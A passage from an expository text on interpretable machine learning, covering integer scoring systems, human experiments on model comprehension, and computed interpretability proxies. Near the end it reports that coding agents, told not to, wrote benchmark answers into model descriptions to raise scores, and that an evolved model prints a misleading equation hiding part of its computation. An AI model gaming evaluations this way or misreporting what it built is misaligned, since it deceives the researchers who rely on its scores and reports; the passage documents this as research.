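Rudin and several collaborators have developed methods that search for the best whole-number points from the start. The first was the Supersparse Linear Integer Model, or SLIM, which Ustun, Tracà and Rudin (2013), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification*, designed for yes-or-no predictions. It solves

minimize (share of cases misclassified) + C × ‖λ‖₀, subject to λⱼ ∈ {−5, −4, …, 5}

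where λⱼ is the number of points for feature j, ‖λ‖₀ counts the features with non-zero points, and the analyst can choose a different set of allowed values. SLIM does not give probabilities. Its successor, RiskSLIM, does, because Ustun and Rudin replaced the error rate with the logistic loss:

minimize (1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C × ‖λ‖₀, subject to λⱼ ∈ {−5, −4, …, 5}

Here sᵢ is the total score of case i, including an intercept, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and −1 if it didn't. The predicted risk is 1 / (1 + e^(−sᵢ)). A prediction of 80% adds 0.22 to the sum if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes increase the loss a lot.

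The search is difficult because there are about 14 billion possible cards with exactly five of 30 features and points from −5 to 5, even before choosing an intercept. RiskSLIM divides the possibilities into regions and calculates a loss for each region that no card in it can beat. If it has already found a card with a lower loss than that, it discards the region. On one artificial dataset with 50,000 cases and 20 variables, it found a good card in nine minutes and the best one in just under four hours.

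When the search finishes, the analyst knows that no other card under the same constraints fits the training data better. If the card is still inaccurate, the constraints are too strict. With rounding, the analyst can't tell whether the constraints or the procedure caused the inaccuracy. The analyst can also add requirements, such as a limit on the number of age thresholds, before the search begins.

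Ustun and Rudin compared RiskSLIM on six datasets with six methods that round the coefficients of a penalized logistic regression. They measured AUC and calibration (how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies). Among cards with at most five features, RiskSLIM had the best held-out calibration on five of the datasets and the best AUC on five.

Jung and colleagues found no such advantage over their own procedure. SLIM and select-regress-and-round both classified 86% of cases correctly on average across the 21 datasets, and their results were nearly identical even on the seven where SLIM found the best solution in the time allowed. The two findings are compatible. Jung and colleagues counted correct yes-or-no answers at a single cut-off. Small errors in the points rarely change those answers, whereas calibration depends on every score. The rounding methods also differed. Most of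 those in the RiskSLIM tests used heavy penalties to reduce the model to five features, whereas Jung and colleagues selected the features first.

*FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) explains that a lasso penalty strong enough to leave only a few features also shrinks their coefficients, and that rounding then adds a second error. In the paper's example, coefficients of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0.

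They also remove a restriction in RiskSLIM, where one point always changes the log odds by exactly 1. The card in the worked example, with points worth 0.4, is therefore outside its search. FasterRisk adds a multiplier m and solves

minimize Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢsᵢ/m)), subject to ‖λ‖₀ ≤ k, λⱼ ∈ {−5, −4, …, 5} and m > 0

In the worked example, m is 2.5. The user still sees only whole-number points because m affects only the table that converts scores into risks. FasterRisk first finds a good set of k features with ordinary decimal coefficients, then swaps features one at a time to find other sets that fit almost as well. For each set, it tries about 20 multipliers and rounds the coefficients in sequence, accounting for the errors from earlier rounding.

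FasterRisk takes minutes and does not guarantee the best card, but it had a higher AUC than RiskSLIM on the six datasets in the comparison, mainly because it searches a much larger set of cards. RiskSLIM had a 15-minute limit, which it exceeded on one credit dataset whenever the card had more than one feature. FasterRisk still did better when Liu and colleagues extended the limit to an hour.

FasterRisk also gives the user a choice of cards. Two of its cards for judging whether a breast lesion is malignant had held-out AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859:

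| Feature | Card 1 | Card 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Oval shape | −2 | – |
| Irregular shape | 4 | 4 |
| Well-defined margin | −5 | −5 |
| Spiky margin | 2 | 2 |
| Aged 45 or over | – | 1 |
| Aged 60 or over | 3 | 3 |

A 65-year-old whose lesion has an irregular shape and a well-defined margin scores 2 on the first card and 3 on the second, and both scores mean a 50% risk. For a 50-year-old whose lesion has an oval shape and a well-defined margin, the cards give risks of 6.0% and 9.7%. A doctor could choose the card that makes more medical sense. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) uses a modified version of SLIM to search among near-best cards for the one that most favors a given group.

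### Newer scoring systems

*RegScore* (2025) extends scoring systems from yes-or-no outcomes to numerical ones. Doctors diagnose some diseases by checking whether a measurement passes a threshold, and a scoring system that estimates the measurement itself shows how close a patient is to that threshold. One version takes about 55 seconds to build.

*Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) chooses a card's points to maximize the net benefit of the resulting decisions. Net benefit is the share of all patients who receive treatment they need, minus a penalty for those treated needlessly. Treating anyone with a risk above 10% implies that one needed treatment is worth nine needless ones. At that threshold, a card that leads to 80 needed and 180 needless treatments among 1,000 patients has a net benefit of 0.08 − 0.18/9 = 0.06. A card can do well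 on this measure even if its probabilities are inaccurate far from the threshold.

Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, argue that even small whole-number weights can be too complicated, because people are prone to mistakes when adding numbers like +5 and −3 under time pressure. Their system, AgentScore, therefore allows only checklists in which every item counts for one point. They cite Dawes's results to argue that equal weights need not reduce accuracy much. A language model proposes medically sensible items, and separate software tests them on patient data and selects which to keep. On eight prediction tasks with hospital data, AgentScore beat existing methods for building scores, and its AUC was comparable to that of more flexible interpretable models.

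One of its checklists estimates the risk of death in cystic fibrosis, and two points put a patient in the high-risk group. Patients get one point if their lung function is at most 50% of the expected level and another if it is at most 30%. Anyone at or below 30% gets both points, so that item effectively has a weight of two. Patients also get a point if their lung function has fallen by at least 15% from its best level in five years. Adding up the points is easy, but checking this last item requires looking up five years of records.

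### What using a model by hand rules out

A person can add up perhaps five or ten items, and each has to be a yes-or-no question or a choice among a few ranges, so continuous variables lose detail. The first breast-lesion card gives a woman with an oval lesion and none of the other listed features a risk of 22.8% the day before her 60th birthday and 42.4% the day after. More age ranges would make the steps smaller but the card longer. The number of variables can also understate the work. The five-variable version of the bail rule, for example, had 14 separate point values.

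Many inputs also depend on an expert. The breast-lesion card can't be used until a radiologist has judged the shape and margin of the lesion. It can make sense for an expert to supply the inputs and the model to combine them. Dawes concluded that people are good at noticing the right things but bad at combining them. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did.

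A person can also use a card correctly without understanding it. The five-variable bail rule subtracts three points for one type of defense lawyer. A clerk could apply this rule in seconds without knowing whether these lawyers persuade their clients to come to court or have more reliable clients to begin with. Points also have all the problems of regression weights. A card fitted to the old pneumonia data might well subtract a point for asthma, and a nurse who added up the points correctly could then send home patients with asthma who need hospital care.

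## What have experiments with people found?

Researchers have measured separate abilities, such as predicting a model's output, making good use of its advice and noticing its mistakes, because no single test can show whether people understand a model. A nurse, for example, can add up a risk score correctly without understanding it. A model that helps people with one of these abilities may not help with the others.

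### Apartment prices with visible or hidden coefficients

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 crowd workers in the United States and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York, with help from a linear regression. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and distance from the subway. The researchers varied two things about the model:

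- It used either two variables (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight.
- Its coefficients were either visible or hidden.

For ordinary apartments, the two models made the same predictions when rounded to the nearest $100,000, so any difference in people's behavior came from the presentation.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups, one of which had no model. After ten practice apartments, each person with a model went through twelve new apartments. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

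### Predicting the model's output

People who saw the coefficients of the two-variable model guessed its predictions much better than the other groups. The test statistics imply a difference of roughly 0.9 standard deviations. The formula was easy to learn, since each bathroom added $350,000 and each square foot $1,000. In a pilot for a later experiment, people who had seen this formula gave first estimates, before seeing the model's prediction, that were closer to it than other people's.

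With the eight-variable model, the group that saw the coefficients made the largest errors of the four groups, larger even than those that saw no coefficients. The researchers had not predicted this, but it happened again in the second experiment. Few people can work out an eight-term sum in their heads, and some of the terms may have looked wrong. For example, the model had a negative weight on the total number of rooms, for the same kind of reason as the weight of −0.74 in the earlier apartment example.

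### Following good predictions

The model priced ordinary apartments better than people did, so participants would have done best by copying it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected people to follow the two-variable model with visible coefficients more closely than the eight-variable model with hidden ones. They found no significant difference, although the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of $50,000. Participants with any version of the model did better than those without one, but worse than the model alone.

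In the first experiment, people were slightly more confident in the short, visible model than in the long, hidden one, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they did not follow it any more closely. The second experiment had 750 new participants and used prices one-tenth as high, to bring them closer to typical American prices. The main results were the same, except that the difference in confidence was no longer significant.

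The third experiment, with 1,000 people, used another measure. Participants estimated all the prices on their own, then saw the model and could change their minds:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and revises the estimate to $900,000 has moved half of the way to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The weight did not differ significantly between the short, visible model and the long, hidden one. Labeling the hidden model "Human Expert" also made no significant difference to the weight.

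### Catching mistakes

The last two apartments in the first experiment were unusual. One had one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the other, which the researchers had invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overprices such apartments because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, no matter how few bedrooms there are.

People who saw the coefficients corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment less than people who didn't, even though seeing that coefficient might have helped them notice the problem. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second, much smaller than the benefit of seeing the coefficients when predicting the model's output. For the two-bathroom apartment, people who saw the coefficients made less accurate estimates, and people with no model made the most accurate ones.

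In the third experiment, this disadvantage disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, participants had already studied each apartment and written down their own price, so they may have been more likely to notice when one was odd. Second, in the first two experiments, participants had just guessed the model's prediction. Those who could see the coefficients of the two-variable model guessed it well, so they may have started from a number that was too high.

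The fourth experiment distinguished between these explanations. Its 800 participants all used the two-variable model, and none had to guess its predictions. Visible coefficients still made people worse at correcting the model when it priced two apartments too high, so having to guess the predictions cannot be the whole cause. Half the participants also saw a message in red that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the message corrected the price more, and among them visible coefficients no longer made a significant difference. This is good evidence that the coefficients had distracted people from the apartment.

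Coefficients can still help people find a model's faults. The researchers chose the unusual apartments by reading the coefficients and working out where the model would fail, and an analyst can do the same before anyone uses a model. But a buyer pricing one apartment may do better with a warning about unusual cases than with a formula.

### Rules, trees and tables

Other experiments have tested models made of rules. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. They wrote the rules by hand and made the questions about aliens who needed meals or medicines, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. The analysis covers 367 of the 900 crowd workers, mainly because the others did not pass the practice questions. Participants chose a recommendation that followed from the rules,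 checked a given one, and said whether changing one input would alter the answer.

The researchers varied the length of the rules, the number of times each input appeared, and the number of new concepts. A new concept here is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules, sometimes under a name of its own. In a housing model, the rules might define a "family home" as an apartment with at least three bedrooms and a school within a kilometer, and then use that term elsewhere. The table gives the average extra time that people needed for a correct answer:

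| Change to the rules | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more new concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| One more term in each rule's output | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| One more line | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| One more repetition of the inputs | 0.9 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

New concepts slowed readers the most, and the effect of repetition was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A penalty based only on the number of lines in a rule set would therefore leave out much of what slows readers down.

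Lage and colleagues found that people were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the conditions each time than when they used a named concept. The researchers had expected names to help, because they make the rules shorter. The result fits Miller's point that a chunk has to be a unit the person already finds meaningful. Participants saw each definition for only one question, so they had to look it up and couldn't get used to it. An appraiser who uses the term "family home" every day might well find the named version easier.

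None of these changes had a significant effect on the share of correct answers. The researchers had told people to put accuracy first and speed second, so the added difficulty probably mainly made them slower. People did make more mistakes when asked what would happen if an input changed than when asked to work out a recommendation, and they took 9 to 21 seconds longer.

The layout of a model also affects how well people can use it. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) had business students classify cases, check statements about a model and decide whether two models were equivalent. They recorded the students' accuracy, speed and confidence. The students had never used any of the three formats, and they did better with decision tables, in which exactly one entry applies to each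 case, than with trees or rules. Since a table, a tree and a set of rules can all express the same function, this advantage comes from the model's layout rather than its mathematical form.

For trees, the amount a person has to read seems to matter more than the size of the tree. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, asked 69 people 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves. They varied the number of leaves, the number of branches at each split and the "question depth", which is the depth of the deepest leaf a person must reach to answer. Question depth had the most influence. This supports Lipton's suggestion that one kind of simulatability depends on the work per prediction. However, the trees were too small to show how people would cope with one that has thousands of leaves.

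### Choosing the more accurate of two models

Being able to predict a model's output does not necessarily help a person judge whether the model is good. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, gave 796 crowd workers ten pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices. In each pair, one model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. All the test listings were in New York, so the New York model was more accurate. Participants had to pick the more accurate model using bar charts of each variable's importance.

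The charts came from one of four sources. Two were the weights of a ridge or lasso regression. The third was SHAP, a popular post-hoc method that divides a black box's prediction among its inputs. The fourth was a set of random numbers, which served as a placebo. There were also two versions of the data. The "dense" version had 19 numerical columns, and the "sparse" version added eight more, mostly categories coded as zeros and ones. "Sparse" here describes the data and not the model. The table shows the share of correct choices:

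| Source of the chart | Dense data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people with random charts chose the model with the smaller error on the example in front of them, which was the right choice for six of the ten sparse examples. Ridge regression, the simplest model, was the most helpful on dense data, where it raised people's accuracy by 5.6 percentage points compared with the placebo, but the least helpful on sparse data, where it lowered accuracy by 13.5 points. SHAP raised accuracy by 3.1 points on dense data and 9.3 points on sparse data. Whether a chart showed one variable or 19 made no measurable difference.

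The task was hard because the importance of each variable is little help in predicting how a model will perform in another city. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that regression weights are unhelpful in general, but better evidence that the advantage models with few variables had in the apartment study does not extend to every task.

### Are "interpretable" models easier to understand?

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, compared interpretable models with black boxes. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. The education models predicted whether a Portuguese student would fail, and the housing models predicted whether a house near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant saw one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one random forest, with or without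 SHAP. For each model, they had to anticipate the output for one case and name the variable that mattered most overall.

Neither task showed a significant difference between interpretable models and black boxes in either field. Participants rated the interpretable models as more confusing in both fields, although according to the paper's discussion, none of its four measures differed.

Several features of the study made a difference hard to find. Participants answered only one question of each kind per model. The black boxes came with a ranking of their variables by importance, so even the version without SHAP included some explanation. A teacher can also guess, without looking at any model, that a student with poor grades will fail. In the New York experiments, participants had to guess a price, which is much harder to get right by common sense. Bell and colleagues also acknowledge that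 their second question confused some people, because it showed a single student or house but was about the model as a whole.

People misread the two models in different ways. Of the 76 people who saw the housing tree, 30 named the size of the living area as the most important variable, 24 the size of the house above ground and 20 the house's grade. Of the 84 who saw the linear regression, 71 named the grade. Many readers of the tree apparently picked the variable in the top question or in one of the bottom ones, even though the instructions explained which variables were important. A variable that the tree uses in many places can matter more overall than the one in the top question. The linear formula, by contrast, helped people name the most important variable but did little to help them anticipate a single output.

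### Ratings and performance

When Herm and colleagues tested the trade-off chart, the medical students' median ratings out of seven on the heart data were 6 for a decision tree, 5 for a random forest, 4 for linear regression, 3.5 for a support vector machine and 2 for a neural network. The students may have lacked the background to read the display for linear regression.

A second experiment shows how much such ratings depend on presentation. In it, 98 people rated a neural network that looked for tumors in brain scans. The median rating was 2 without an explanation and 6 when the researchers highlighted the part of the scan behind a prediction or showed similar scans. The higher rating equals that of the decision tree on the heart data, although the network had not changed. Herm and colleagues studied which explanations people preferred, whether or not they were correct. They did not test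 whether anyone understood the models or made better decisions.

In other studies, ratings matched performance only some of the time. In the experiments with rules, people rated the slower questions as harder, which roughly matched the effort involved. But crowd workers earn more per hour when they finish quickly, which may partly explain those ratings. In the study of teachers and real-estate workers, about a third of the ratings indicated confusion, and in education the confused participants were generally worse at anticipating outputs. People were more confident in the two-variable price model but did not use it better. Bell and colleagues also cite research in an employment service, where staff preferred a system whose explanations made no sense to them over one with no explanations. People may therefore rate a model highly because they are comfortable using it, whether or not they use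 it correctly.

### Do people understand the variables?

A short formula is of little use to someone who doesn't know what its variables mean. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, developed and validated a questionnaire that measures how well people understand a model's input variables. It comes close to a practical test of Lipton's decomposability, at least for the inputs.

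People rate each variable from 1 to 5 on eight statements if it is numerical or nine if it is categorical, and the average is the variable's score. For a credit score in a loan decision, five of the eight statements are about comprehension, such as whether the person knows what the variable measures and can tell a high value from a low one. The other three are about whether the variable is important for the outcome, whether the model should use it and whether its influence is fair. The variable's score therefore mixes understanding with approval. Someone who fully understands "age" but strongly objects to its use in lending could give five 5s and three 1s, for an average of 3.5.

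*Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a proof of concept that used the scale to choose variables for two models. One predicted which telephone customers would change provider, and the other used medical measurements to predict whether a person smoked. For each model, the researchers picked the ten most useful variables and kept the five that volunteers had rated most understandable. They compared the result with a model that used the five most useful variables. Accuracy remained high, and the researchers thought the explanations looked clearer, but they left tests with users for later. The volunteers came from the networks of the researchers and participants, so their ratings may not match those of the people who would use such models.

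In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg (2026) reported some measurable changes in the quality of the explanations and recommended interviews to find further improvements. The questionnaire for judging explanations includes items such as whether the relationship between the data and the predictions is vague. The answers are ratings, so they don't show whether well-understood variables help people predict a model's output or catch its mistakes.

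### Which properties helped with which tasks

Across these experiments, the properties that helped people depended on the task:

| Task | Helped | Did not help, or hindered |
|---|---|---|
| Working out an output | Two variables with visible coefficients, short paths through a tree, few new concepts | Visible coefficients for eight variables |
| Naming the most important variable | A linear formula | A tree diagram |
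| Following good predictions | Nothing clearly | Fewer variables with visible coefficients |
| Correcting a mistake on an unusual case | A warning, and perhaps making one's own estimate first | Visible coefficients |
| Choosing the more accurate model | SHAP on sparse data, ridge regression slightly on dense data | Showing fewer variables, ridge regression on sparse data |

The evidence is strongest for the first row, where studies of regressions, rules and trees all found that people do better or work faster when they have less to process. The finding about mistakes appeared in three of the four apartment experiments, but all of them used the same kind of model, the same neighborhood and a similar error. It might not hold for a doctor using a risk score or a loan officer using a tree.

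Most participants were crowd workers or students who had never seen the model and had nothing at stake. The teachers and real-estate workers knew their fields, but they spent only about nine or ten minutes on the survey. Practice could change the results considerably, since people can learn a formula, a set of terms or a tree layout that slows them down at first. The researchers who found the asthma error in the pneumonia model had medical knowledge and time to examine its parts. A short experiment with people new to the model can't show how often such a team would find an error, or whether it would find fewer in a black box with a post-hoc explanation.

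## Can interpretability be scored without people?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues needed 3,800 participants to compare a few ways of presenting one kind of model. Software that searches through thousands of candidate models cannot test each one on people, so it needs a proxy that it can compute. The simplest proxies count a model's parts, and the most ambitious replace the human reader with a language model.

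### Counting parts

Counting weights or leaves works reasonably well within one type of model, but it gives no common unit for comparing a regression with a tree. Operations can be counted in every model, but some are harder for a person to do than others. The apartment formula takes three multiplications and three additions or subtractions, and a tree with six levels takes at most six comparisons, so the two would tie. Yet checking whether an apartment is larger than 60 square meters is easier than multiplying its area by 3,000.

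In *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024) deal with the missing common unit by first ranking models by type, in a fixed order taken from earlier work. They use the number of parameters only to rank models within a type. If the fixed order places linear models above trees, a regression with 500 weights counts as more interpretable than a tree with three questions. They applied the scale to predictions of bicycle traffic in four cities. Among the models usually considered interpretable, those ranked as more interpretable predicted less accurately. Obster and colleagues describe the ranking of types as subjective, and a different order could change that result.

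### Measuring what a model computes

Another approach is to study only how a model's predictions respond to its inputs, which allows comparisons between any two models. *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2019) proposes three such measures.

The first measure is the number of features (variables) the model uses. For each variable, software takes a sample of rows and replaces the variable's value in each row with a different value from the data. The variable counts as used if any prediction changes. On Boston house prices, samples of 500 rows always gave the right number for decision trees, while samples of ten rows were off by 0.28 variables on average.

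The second measure, interaction strength, is the share of the variation in the predictions that separate curves for single variables cannot reproduce. To draw the curve for floor area, software takes apartments close to a given size, changes the size slightly and records the average change in the predicted price. It then adds up these average changes from the smallest size to the largest. If f(x) is the model's prediction, f₀ the average prediction and a(x) the sum of f₀ and all the curves, then

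interaction strength = Σ(f(x) − a(x))² / Σ(f(x) − f₀)²

In the earlier model, an apartment sells for 40,000 more if it has both an elevator and a balcony. If all four combinations are equally common, the average prediction is 10,000, and each curve adds or subtracts 10,000. The sum of the curves therefore misses every prediction by 10,000, and the interaction strength is 4 × 10,000² / (3 × 10,000² + 30,000²), or 0.33. An additive model without pair terms scores 0.

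The third measure, main-effect complexity, describes how complicated the curves are. Software approximates each curve with straight segments, adding segments until they explain 95% of its variation or reach a set maximum. The complexity of curve j is

Cⱼ = number of segments + number of segments that slope − 1

A straight line scores 1, and a curve that falls and then rises scores 3. The model's score is the average over all its curves, weighted by how much each one varies:

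main-effect complexity = Σ VⱼCⱼ / Σ Vⱼ

where Vⱼ is the variance of curve j. If the curve for area is straight, the curve for age falls and then rises, and area has three times the variance of age, the model scores (3 × 1 + 1 × 3) / 4 = 1.5.

An analyst can use these measures to discover that a black box computes something simple. Molnar and colleagues searched for models that predict the quality of white wines from 11 chemical properties. One model they found, a support vector machine, had an interaction strength of 0 and a main-effect complexity of 1, so it behaved almost exactly like a weighted sum. An analyst could replace it with a linear model and lose little accuracy. The support vector machine's average error was 0.58 on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.41 for the most accurate model, a set of boosted trees with an interaction strength of 0.64.

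The measures cover three of Räz's four dimensions of interpretability but not the fourth, the number of parts. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that a short tree can therefore score badly even though a reader could easily follow it. Their interaction measure also treats two-variable interactions the same as five-variable ones, although two-variable interactions are much easier to plot.

### Building a model one step at a time

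Two models with the same number of parts can differ in how easy they are to explain. *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) compares two decision trees that distinguish two species of iris. Each has three questions and misclassifies two of the 50 flowers. The first question in one tree separates most of the flowers correctly, while the first question in the other is of little use until the reader has seen the rest.

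To measure this difference, Bertsimas and colleagues treat a model as the end of a path of small steps, such as setting one coefficient or adding one question. They score a model by the errors of all the models along the path:

L(m) = minimum over all paths to m of Σ γᵏ × c(mₖ)

Here c(mₖ) is the error after step k, and the constant γ sets how much later steps count compared with earlier ones. A lower L means a more interpretable model.

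Their example predicts a child's age from height and weight, which have a correlation of 0.9. The least-squares coefficients are 2.12 for height and −0.94 for weight. The weight coefficient is negative for the same reason as the rooms coefficient in the apartment example. The table compares two ways of building this model with a third path, which makes the best possible change at each step but ends at a slightly less accurate model.

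| Path | Error after step 1 | Error after step 2 | Total if γ = 1 | Total if γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height, then weight | 1.13 | 0.25 | 1.38 | 36.3 |
| Weight, then height | 4.74 | 0.25 | 4.99 | 72.4 |
| Best change at each step | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 43.2 |

When γ is 1, the model at the end of the third path is more interpretable than the least-squares model. Extra steps can lower the least-squares model's total a little, but not below 0.81. When γ is 10, the least-squares model is more interpretable. As γ grows very large, the score depends only on the number of steps, which is the number of non-zero coefficients for a linear model and the number of questions for a tree. As γ approaches zero, the score favors models built by taking the best available step each time.

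The "price" in the title is the accuracy that an analyst gives up to reach a given level of L. In an example with test scores at California schools, the analyst starts from a model that uses only the share of students with subsidized lunches. Its mean squared error is 0.122. Four steps, which add three variables and revise the original coefficient, reduce the error to 0.097. The best linear model with all ten variables has an error of 0.095, so the analyst gives up only 0.002 by stopping after the four steps.

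The study did not test whether people find such models easier to understand. The analyst also has to choose γ and decide what counts as a step. Comparing a tree with a regression would mean assuming that adding a question to the tree and setting a coefficient in the regression are equally difficult for a reader.

### A score fitted to people's answers

Survey answers can set the weights that analysts must choose themselves in other scores. In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) generated 1,000 random formulas and asked 334 people eight multiple-choice questions each. Half the questions tested simulatability, for example by asking which of four numbers was closest to a formula's output. The others tested decomposability, for example by asking whether the output stayed within limits as one variable changed. People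 also rated their confidence in each answer.

The researchers grouped formulas with similar features and multiplied each group's share of correct answers by its average confidence. They then fitted a linear model to the 73 groups that had enough answers:

score = 79.1 − 0.2s − 0.5o − 3.4a − 4.5c

- s is the number of symbols, counting variables, constants and operations.
- o is the number of operations.
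- a is the number of operations other than basic arithmetic, such as a cosine or a square root.
- c is the number of times that one of these harder operations applies directly to the result of another.

The apartment formula, 50,000 + 3,000 × area − 800 × age − 5,000 × distance, has 13 symbols (four constants, three variables and six operations), so it scores 79.1 − 0.2 × 13 − 0.5 × 6 = 73.5. The formula cos(sin(area)) has only three symbols, but both of its operations are hard and one is applied to the other, so it scores 79.1 − 0.6 − 1.0 − 6.8 − 4.5 = 66.2. Ranking the two formulas by symbol count alone would reverse their order.

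This is the only one of these scores based on people's performance, but it applies to a narrow range of formulas. Each extra variable in a weighted sum lowers the score by 1.8 points, so a regression with 44 variables would have a negative score, which is impossible for a share of correct answers. The survey's formulas were too small to support conclusions about models of that size. The score also explained only about half of the variation between groups of formulas. The respondents came from university departments and online forums, including one for people who enjoy mathematics, so they were probably better at reading formulas than most users of a model.

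Virgolin and colleagues also used the score in software that evolves formulas to fit data. At similar points in the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, the software usually found more accurate formulas using the score than when it just kept formulas short. The researchers also thought the formulas were easier to read, but did not test them on new readers.

### A language model as the reader

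In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced the survey respondents with a language model. They wanted statistical models that AI agents can use when they analyze data on their own. Their interpretability score is the share of questions about a statistical model that a language model answers correctly after reading only the text that the statistical model prints about itself.

Each test starts with artificial data from a known function, such as 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus noise, along with a third variable that has no effect. Software fits a model to the data, and the model prints a description. A regression might print 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01. The language model, usually GPT-4o, receives this text and a question, such as what the model predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other variables are 0. An answer close enough to 5.97 passes. There are 200 questions in six categories:

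| Category | Questions | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 32 | Which variable matters most? |
| Point simulation | 43 | What is the prediction for this case? |
| Sensitivity analysis | 32 | How does the prediction change if x₀ rises by one? |
| Counterfactual reasoning | 28 | Which value of x₀ would give this prediction? |
| Structural understanding | 28 | Can someone compute a prediction in ten operations or fewer? |
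| Complex function simulation | 37 | What is the prediction when the data follow a curve or have thresholds? |

The researchers used 43 of the questions to develop new models and held out the other 157. Coding agents (Claude Code and Codex) repeatedly rewrote the program for a regression model, each time checking its accuracy on 65 datasets and its score on the 43 questions. Nine runs produced 467 models. The table compares some of these models with existing methods on the held-out questions. The accuracy rank is the average position among all the models, from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst.

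| Model | Accuracy rank | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5, a tabular foundation model | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| HingeEBM (evolved) | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline (evolved) | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| HingeGAM (evolved) | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Ordinary linear regression | 0.60–0.82 | 0.69 |

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) scored 0.49. HingeEBM was nearly as accurate as TabPFN, and its interpretability score was slightly higher than that of ordinary regression. This would be strong evidence against a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy if the score measured what people can understand.

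The evolved models did help AI agents. Singh and colleagues gave the models to four data-analysis agents, which answered research questions about 13 datasets. GPT-4o graded the answers against analyses by human experts. The agents' average grades rose by between 8% and 73%, with the weakest agent improving the most.

### How much depends on the evaluator

To check whether the score depended on GPT-4o, Singh and colleagues had two other language models score 41 of the models. The correlation with GPT-4o's scores was 0.83 for GPT-5.4 and 0.85 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The evaluators therefore ranked the models in broadly the same order, but their scores could be very different. When GPT-5.4 was the evaluator, the scores for TabPFN and the EBM fell to about zero, and the score for ordinary gradient boosting fell from 0.53 to 0.15. GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the text did not contain the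 necessary information, whereas GPT-4o sometimes guessed correctly, so lucky guesses may explain much of the 0.17 that TabPFN scored with GPT-4o.

A more basic problem, as the EBM's result shows, is that the score measures the printed text as well as the model. An EBM's printout grows with the data and becomes hard for a language model to use. Doctors would look at graphs of the same curves, and a near-zero score is no evidence that they would find those graphs hard to read.

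When the researchers repeated the whole search with GPT-5.4 as the evaluator, the best evolved models scored 0.71 to 0.73, only slightly above ordinary regression's 0.69. Many of the successful models in that run were variants of linear regression, and others were small trees.

### When the printed equation is not the model

The researchers told the coding agents not to write answers to the questions into the models' text, but some did. Their models scored well on the 43 development questions and much worse on the held-out ones. Once the researchers excluded the models with large drops, the correlation between the two scores was 0.65. Held-out questions guard well against memorized answers, but they do not stop a model from printing a misleading description.

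HingeEBM predicts in two stages. It first adds up straight-line segments for each variable, and if the remaining errors show enough of a pattern, it trains an EBM to correct them. The printed text leaves out the EBM and reduces the segments to one slope per variable. In one example, the true effect of x₂ has a slope of 0.3 below zero and 1.5 above it. The model prints this equation under the heading "Ridge Regression":

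y = 1.97x₀ + 0.52x₁ + 1.54x₂ − 0.12

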